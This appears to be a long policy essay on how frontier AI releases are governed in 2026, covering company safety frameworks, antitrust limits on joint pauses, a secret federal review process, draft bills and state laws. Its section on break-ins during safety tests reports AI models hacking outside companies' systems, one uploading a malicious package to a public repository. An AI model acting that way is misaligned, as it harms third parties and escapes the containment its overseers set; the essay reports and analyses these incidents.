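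Amodei makes a more direct case for self-governance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes that one careful company can raise standards across the industry, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy its published safety methods, and its reputation attracts staff whom they also want. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The claim is plausible, but it rests on Amodei's own observation. The process probably works better for practices that are cheap to copy than for a decision to delay a profitable model.

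There is better evidence that company frameworks influence governments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and some of those laws now require developers to publish a framework and follow it. So even critics of self-governance have benefited from companies trying it first.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

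*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), the broadest test of the 2023 commitments, scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures and found mixed results. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The zeros are better evidence of poor transparency than of poor protection, because a company that neglects its security gets the same score as one that doesn't disclose it, but outsiders who have to rely on the commitments cannot distinguish the two either.

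In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and published the lapses it found. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its policy page. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin its policy called for. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but its remedies were less reassuring. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the specific safety margin. Both changes had respectable reasons, including the poor quality of rushed tests, but they show how a company that writes its own rules can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

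In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable precautions. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rating applied after safeguards and the new one applies before them. OpenAI did loosen its limits, however, by saying it might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment from the time, found the new structure more sensible and its treatment of misaligned models better, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not specify how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

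According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, the third version replaced this commitment with a list of plans the company expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful could set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before facing the problem it describes.

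Anthropic's defenders say that critics misread the old policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers a charge of bad faith, but it also means that the earlier promise to pause was weaker than many readers, and perhaps some policymakers, had supposed.

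Google's framework also lets the company consider whether comparable public models have weaker safeguards. All three leading developers have therefore reserved the right to lower their standards in response to a competitor. The argument for this is sound, since withholding a dangerous ability achieves less when people can get it elsewhere. But competition was the main reason to doubt voluntary promises, and developers now accept it as a reason to relax them. Weaker promises were common at other companies too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve.

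The best evidence for developer-set limits is OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, which its own framework required and no government had ordered. Anthropic replaced its hard commitment with public goals and reports on whether it meets them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal it met early, which was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. The company set that goal in February with a deadline of January 2027, and announced in October that it had met it.

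These examples show that a company will accept a few weeks' delay and some real expense to follow its own policy, but no developer has yet had to give up its market position to do so. The stakes are rising. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

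### Break-ins during safety tests

The most serious failures of 2026 happened before release, during the tests that safety frameworks depend on. Mascellino links the September accord's clause on unintended hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google had to make a similar disclosure.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

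Anthropic put only part of the blame on the human error in the configuration. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Meta's case became public in August, and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed it. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). At least four of the leading developers had thus failed to contain models during tests meant to establish whether those models were dangerous.

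The developers can reasonably reply that they disclosed the incidents and changed their practices in response. OpenAI suspended some of its training. Anthropic published its analysis, including the unflattering part. Amodei's essay reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. The company had committed to admitting them without waiting for a law. A government rule about release dates would also not have prevented the incidents, because the models did the damage while the companies were testing them.

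Even so, the incidents weaken the argument that developers know their models best. Developers may well know more than anyone else and still not know enough. Companies also don't always act on what their staff know. If a New York Times report cited by Basu is right, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor, which the accord recommends, could help with this problem only if executives had to respond to the auditor's findings.

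Amodei himself no longer thinks voluntary measures are enough. In the same essay he calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the pace of frontier development.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

US antitrust law makes it risky for developers to pause together, even though a joint pause is the obvious remedy if each fears that pausing alone would only help its rivals. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products or limit their quality can fall under it even if the motive is public safety. Companies that arrange a joint delay may therefore have to defend it in court, although any one of them may delay its own model for as long as it likes.

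The antitrust risk became concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

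Public statements of a shared opinion are usually weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may fail. It could still discourage cooperation, because company lawyers have to consider how any meeting between rivals would look to a judge. A formal exemption is also risky, because companies with permission to discuss delaying models might use the talks to protect their prices or keep out smaller competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

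Altman's position is easiest to defend for work that doesn't affect competition. Companies can probably exchange jailbreak techniques or agree on how to run a test with little legal risk. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may include much of this work. Agreeing on release dates or capability limits is much riskier, and a president's approval of the meetings is not an antitrust exemption.

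Anthropic's policy includes a way to coordinate without an agreement. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that it has contained catastrophic risks, Anthropic will delay its own models until it can meet the same standard. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Each developer could adopt such a rule separately and respond only to what it sees the others do.

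Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies, since developers keep their most advanced models secret and have reasons to doubt one another's reassurances. An order or statute binding every developer to the same delay would avoid both problems. Officials could inspect what rivals cannot, and companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with one another.

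## The case for executive action under existing powers

A government can make all developers accept a delay that rivals cannot safely arrange among themselves. Supporters of executive action argue that officials should be able to do this immediately under their existing powers. David Sacks has made this case most openly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has given his reasons mainly in letters to Anthropic, and the security agencies' views are known mostly from press reports.

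### Why supporters want officials to act at once

A jailbreak for a popular hosted model can spread among its users within hours. Switching the model off prevents further misuse, but attackers still know about any software flaws they have already found with it. In June, Anthropic's models went offline about a day after Amazon's chief executive described a jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary.

Congress cannot work at that speed, and it sometimes lets existing cybersecurity laws lapse. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended them only for limited periods. This example supports the officials' argument against waiting for legislation, even though it comes from a non-profit group that is suing the administration over the secrecy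 of its AI policy.

Testing before launch cannot reveal everything about a model either. Schneider (2026) points out in *Emergency Pod* that a government knows what a fighter jet can do years before it decides who may buy one. By contrast, a model that a thousand people have tested can still turn out quite differently once the public has it. Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak in Fable 5 is a partial example.

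Some evidence about hacking is also hard to publish. An agency that knows which attacks would work against American power grids cannot describe them in detail without helping attackers. This argument is sound in general but fits the June case poorly because, as far as anyone outside government can tell, the evidence came from Amazon, a private company, and Anthropic believed it had read the report in question.

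Supporters also doubt that a developer can judge its own product fairly. *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, describes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, then dismissed a jailbreak that made the weapon usable. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's conduct had damaged the government's trust. The conflict of interest is real, but it does not show that this jailbreak was dangerous.

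The last argument is that officials can reverse an order once the developer has fixed the fault. The Commerce Department did lift the June controls after 18 days, but Lutnick's conditions on Anthropic stayed in place after that.

Some of the administration's critics accept part of this case. The Center for American Progress grants that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official whom Schneider interviewed four days after the order, did not know whether the flaw needed fixing within half a day or there was time for more discussion. That is probably the most important factual question about the June order, and the government has published nothing to answer it.

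The speed of executive action is a better argument for an emergency stop than for a standing system of review. A planned review doesn't require officials to improvise. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the restricted launch, which was enough time to write down what the company had to prove.

### The change from a hands-off policy

The administration had spent most of the previous year and a half removing controls on AI. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

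The Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule that same month. The rule set licensing requirements for exports of advanced AI chips around the world and, for the first time, restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and burden companies with new requirements.

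Thirteen months later, the same department restricted two models through a private letter to one company. McGuire found it hard to defend the government cutting off Canadians from Fable 5 while it left loopholes through which advanced chips could reach China and did not enforce the published controls on model exports that it had inherited.

The administration can fairly reply that the facts had changed. No model in May 2025 was known to find and combine unknown software flaws as Mythos did, and McGuire credits officials with recognising the danger after April 2026. But he thinks stronger controls on China would have preserved a larger American lead and given officials time to write careful rules at home. He compared the rushed result to homework done the night before. His criticism weakens the argument that there was only time for an emergency order, although it does not help an official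 who has to deal with a dangerous model immediately.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, finds that Trump's June executive order broadly continues the federal preference for voluntary testing, partnerships with industry and existing powers. That reasonably describes the order's text, but the main change was in how forcefully officials used the powers they already had.

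### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a process with these steps:

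1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with selected outside organisations, known as "trusted partners".
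4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. News summaries usually leave out the partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, correctly describes a government preview before models reach the public but omits the partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the June 12 order, notes that Trump set no limit on the partner stage and did not define a trusted partner. A model could in theory stay with the government and a few chosen organisations indefinitely.

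The release of GPT-5.6 followed much the same sequence, from officials to approved companies to the public, although the framework did not exist yet.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for biological weapons in their safety frameworks. The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

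### Why the disclaimer of licensing did not protect Anthropic

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump wrote that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This means only that an agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority for requiring licences. An agency that has such authority from another source can still use it.

Section 5(a) of Trump's order preserves the powers the law already gives federal agencies, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. Lutnick used that power to send Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a given export. Anthropic therefore faced a mandatory licence requirement ten days after Trump had disclaimed one, but the requirement did not conflict with the text of his order. Whether export law covers the use of a hosted model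 is a separate question.

Anthropic could not have enforced a broader promise either, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. That criticism is unfair to the wording but reasonable as a comment on the policy, since a developer who read the order on 2 June would hardly have expected a licence requirement by 12 June. Just Security explains that the president gave up little with the disclaimer, because he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. The disclaimer left his existing powers intact.

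### What is known about the review framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. Protect Democracy quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

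Officials largely left open-source developers out of their briefings to companies that month, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The reason may be innocent, since *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose code is not public. If that description is right, the review leaves out the models that most need a check before release, because nobody can recall them afterward.

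In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Much of what is publicly known about the framework comes from the executive order, and officials may have changed or added to the order's terms in the framework itself.

| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those that pass a threshold of cyber capability | The benchmark and the threshold |
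| How long does a review take? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The actual timetable, and the length of the partner stage |
| Who takes part? | OpenAI and Google have acknowledged reviews of particular models | The full list of companies and the terms they accepted |
| Who gets early access? | Developers and officials choose the partners together | The names and the criteria |
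| Can developers share models with foreign governments? | Nothing | Whether the framework forbids it, a question Conner raises |
| What is the legal basis? | The executive order, which invokes no specific statute | Any other authority that officials rely on |

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, participants, terms and criteria for access, expressly excluding the classified benchmarks. It sued on 1 September. Semafor reported that month that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also urged the White House to publish the framework.

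The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy soon produced 132 pages, but almost all of the content was blacked out, apart from the names of two officials involved in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The Office of the National Cyber Director released even less. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it reached with Protect Democracy in September. According to *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026), the office sent a letter on 30 October withholding in full all 30 records, which totalled 60 pages. It gave national security as one of its reasons. By early December the administration had still not published the framework.

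There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because publishing it would show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most useful and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. This argument does not apply to the timetable, the appeals procedure (if there is one), or the rules for choosing partners. Some of the withheld records may well contain classified details, but officials could remove those and release the rest.

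McGuire thought that publishing the standards would probably help, but that companies could work with secret ones because there are so few frontier developers. Officials can brief each of them. A new developer does not get such a briefing, nor does a hospital that wants early access to defend its systems. Secrecy also extends to test results. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the review by its rules or its results.

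### Whether participation is voluntary

The administration answers its critics that companies take part by choice. Trump used the word "voluntary" in the order, and in July a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission to release GPT-5.6. No known rule penalises a developer for staying out. In June, when Meta had not yet agreed to submit its models for review, the White House called on it to join (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*) but did not order it to.

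Companies also have their own reasons to accept. Just Security, which criticizes the arrangement, argues that leading developers gain influence over who gets early access and can present themselves as responsible while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. This argument partly supports the administration, because companies that expect to benefit do not need to be threatened.

The argument that the process is de facto licensing rests on what a company would risk by refusing. A month of government access does fairly little harm to a developer that is still preparing its launch, but an order after the launch can take the product away from every customer overnight. A cautious company would therefore agree to the review even if it thought such an order unlikely, and officials would never have to mention it. The Center for American Progress makes this argument about OpenAI, which accepted the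 limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic received its order. Altman announced the restricted preview as "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. McGuire had already told Schneider that the voluntary regime was "obviously kind of mandatory".

The Center for American Progress goes too far in suggesting that the government was punishing companies for not complying with a voluntary programme. The framework did not exist on 12 June, and Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release. If Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic refused a demand to fix or withdraw the model. Other developers can learn from this that refusing officials is risky whether or not the request belongs to a formal programme.

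A frontier developer could test the administration's claim by declining a review and launching anyway, but no company is publicly known to have done this since the framework was completed. The later releases do not show what would have happened after a refusal, because OpenAI and Google took part in reviews.

On the evidence so far, companies have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests, although the word describes the law accurately. GPT-5.6 is the best example of de facto licensing, since officials reportedly approved both its first customers and its broad release. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is much weaker, because OpenAI itself imposed the only known delay.

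In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a formal licence. A licence applicant can normally read the criteria, get a decision and challenge a refusal, and a licence then gives it some assurance that it may sell the product. A company that completes the federal review has no known assurance of this kind. Fable 5 went through government testing before its launch, and the Commerce Department still forced it off the market three days later.

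## The case for a blocking power written into law

Supporters of a statutory process accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release but object to how officials did it in June. They want Congress to define what can trigger a block, an agency to publish the standards, outside experts to supply the evidence, and a court to hear the developer's appeal. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), complained two weeks after the June 12 order that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved, and the administration did not seem to know either.

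The best-known version of the proposal is Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June 12 order. Until then he had mainly backed transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody could predict what form the worst risks would take, and he thought a rule written too early might create pointless work while missing the real danger. He believes Mythos Preview ended this uncertainty, at least for cyberattacks. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

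Amodei would limit the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts his plan with one OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which an outside evaluator could not block a model's deployment.

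### From a test result to a block

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which it released with the essay. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The process has four steps:

1. The developer tests its models for the four risks and publishes the results, along with a broader risk report at least every six months.
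2. An independent evaluator, with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, publishes its own assessment.
3. A government agency checks whether the developer completed this work, whether the evaluator was qualified and disinterested and had enough time and access, and whether anyone found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
4. If something is wrong, the agency can seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrects it. In extreme cases it can seek restrictions on models already in use.

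Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency's power at the last step. One is to make the agency sue for any remedy, except when a catastrophe seemed imminent. The agency could then act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another is to let the agency respond only to the failures listed in step 3, and not act on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from the kind of order Anthropic received in June, but it would also stop the agency from acting when its own analysts, perhaps using classified intelligence, found a danger the evaluator had missed.

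Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would give officials more latitude. He proposes a statutory agency, built on CAISI, with 30 days to review a model before release. If a credible and acute threat emerged, the agency could do a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. It would have to give the developer a written determination within 30 days, and the order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

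Rasser also wants remedies to match the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer could restrict access and log its use more closely. Officials would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

Under this process, technical staff who already had test results for Fable 5 would have tried to reproduce Amazon's jailbreak. If Anthropic was right that much weaker public models could do the same thing, the result would probably have been a patch. If David Sacks was right about the danger, officials could have restricted the model on the basis of a written finding. However, attackers could exploit a serious jailbreak during the first three days of the review unless the developer withdrew the model itself. Anthropic's option of an immediate order that a court must later confirm handles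 this better.

Other supporters focus on the developer's rights. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, if officials had to disclose the action and the developer could challenge it in court. It adds that Congress might reserve the power to override the restriction. Rozenshtein writes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off as national security assets, Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, borrows from how software companies handle security flaws. The government would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence, allow a fixed period for repairs, and escalate only if the repairs failed. She also proposes a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that officials and companies agree on what counts as a severe risk.

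### What the supporters have at stake

Anthropic would be regulated under its own proposal. It lost more than any other developer from the lack of a fair procedure in June, and it would benefit greatly from a law that prevented sudden orders. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

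In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk they found within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

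Anthropic said that the draft represented its June framework, but the draft was narrower in ways that help developers. In June the company had proposed action against any significant risk of catastrophe, imminent or not, and against developers without a proper evaluation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. That is plausible if courts would read the narrow new power as replacing the broader ones that officials claimed in June. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates criticized it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

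The other advocates have less money at stake, but they have interests too. The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank that often opposes the Trump administration, and much of its case concerns abuse of presidential power. Rasser works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China and founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Rasser worries that unpredictable shutdowns will drive customers to Chinese models. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, has no obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

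### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat; Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the July version | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
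| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What can stop a model | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary over an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Lack of the required approval | A decision by the Commerce Secretary that its release is unacceptably dangerous |
| Position in early December | July version in committee; Trahan has since revised it | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

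The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

The July version requires more evidence from larger companies. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need an outside body to certify that they follow a chosen safety framework. Only very large developers would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*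 notes that the Secretary's emergency orders could cover models a company uses only internally. This matters because the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. In a press release of 3 December, carried by Targeted News Service, he presented the bill as necessary oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

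The difference between these two bills matters most when the regulator is slow. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the Secretary intervened, so an overworked agency might miss a dangerous one. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait for approval, so an overworked agency would delay safe ones.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models against government standards even before a company used the models internally, and CAISI could limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power for models that pose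 "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months.

The case for a statute centers on how long a block can last and who can appeal it, but sponsors have said much less about these points than about testing. Jacobs's office promises "due process" without describing an appeal, and Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text. Above all, the MONITOR Act needs clear deadlines, because without them an official could keep a model off the market by not deciding.

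The Center for American Progress named the AI Kill Switch Act, along with the FRONTIER Act, as an early attempt to deal with some of these problems. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Republican senator was about to introduce such a bill and that the Senate had no timetable for a vote. Hashim and colleagues leave the AI Kill Switch Act out of their December comparison.

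None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress, but to enact a bill they will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

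### What three states have enacted

Laws in California, New York and Illinois fall between self-governance and a blocking power. They let developers write their own safety policies but attach legal duties to those policies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer breaks its framework or fails to report a critical safety incident, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason as well as a moral one to slow GPT-6 Astra in August, since ignoring its own framework could have brought a fine. But $1 million is trivial for a company of that size, so the fine alone probably doesn't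 explain the delay.

The larger gap in California's law is that a developer can still rewrite its policy without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state can enforce a developer's current commitments but cannot stop the developer from dropping them later. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect.

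The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

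In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 was its milder successor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and those that resembled existing industry practice became law.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, describes them as transparency legislation. None gives officials the power to approve models or stop a release. A fine may deter a developer from releasing a model that its own policy forbids, but if the policy allows the release, the state has little ground to object.

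The states' role became a main point of dispute in Congress. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the preceding draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state law made it harmful on balance. In September a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards that states could exceed, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). None of the three main federal bills now overrides stronger state laws.

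### Capture, delay and the shortage of staff

Critics of Amodei's proposal expect large developers to shape rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generics never reach the market. It quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition."

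The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework partly address this concern, since most start-ups would fall below them. They do not help a large company that publishes its model weights. Such a company cannot recall a model once it is released, so it would have to satisfy the evaluators first, and Anthropic would benefit if a free rival failed the test.

Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since Amazon's private report triggered the June shutdown without independent validation. He would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund the agency with public money instead of industry fees, and require Congress to renew it periodically. These protections would make a statutory agency harder to capture than the process used in June but would not remove the danger. For example, a company might still look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests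 that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

Delay is a harder problem because an agency usually has to publish a draft, collect comments and respond to them before a federal rule can bind anyone. Anthropic released three generations of Fable between June and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven more in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

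One remedy is to put only broad duties in the statute and leave the technical tests to bodies that can revise them quickly. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argues that private verification organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. That may be true of an established industry, but Anthropic's framework acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Rasser expects his 30-day review to run largely alongside the tests that developers already carry out, so it should add little delay to each launch.

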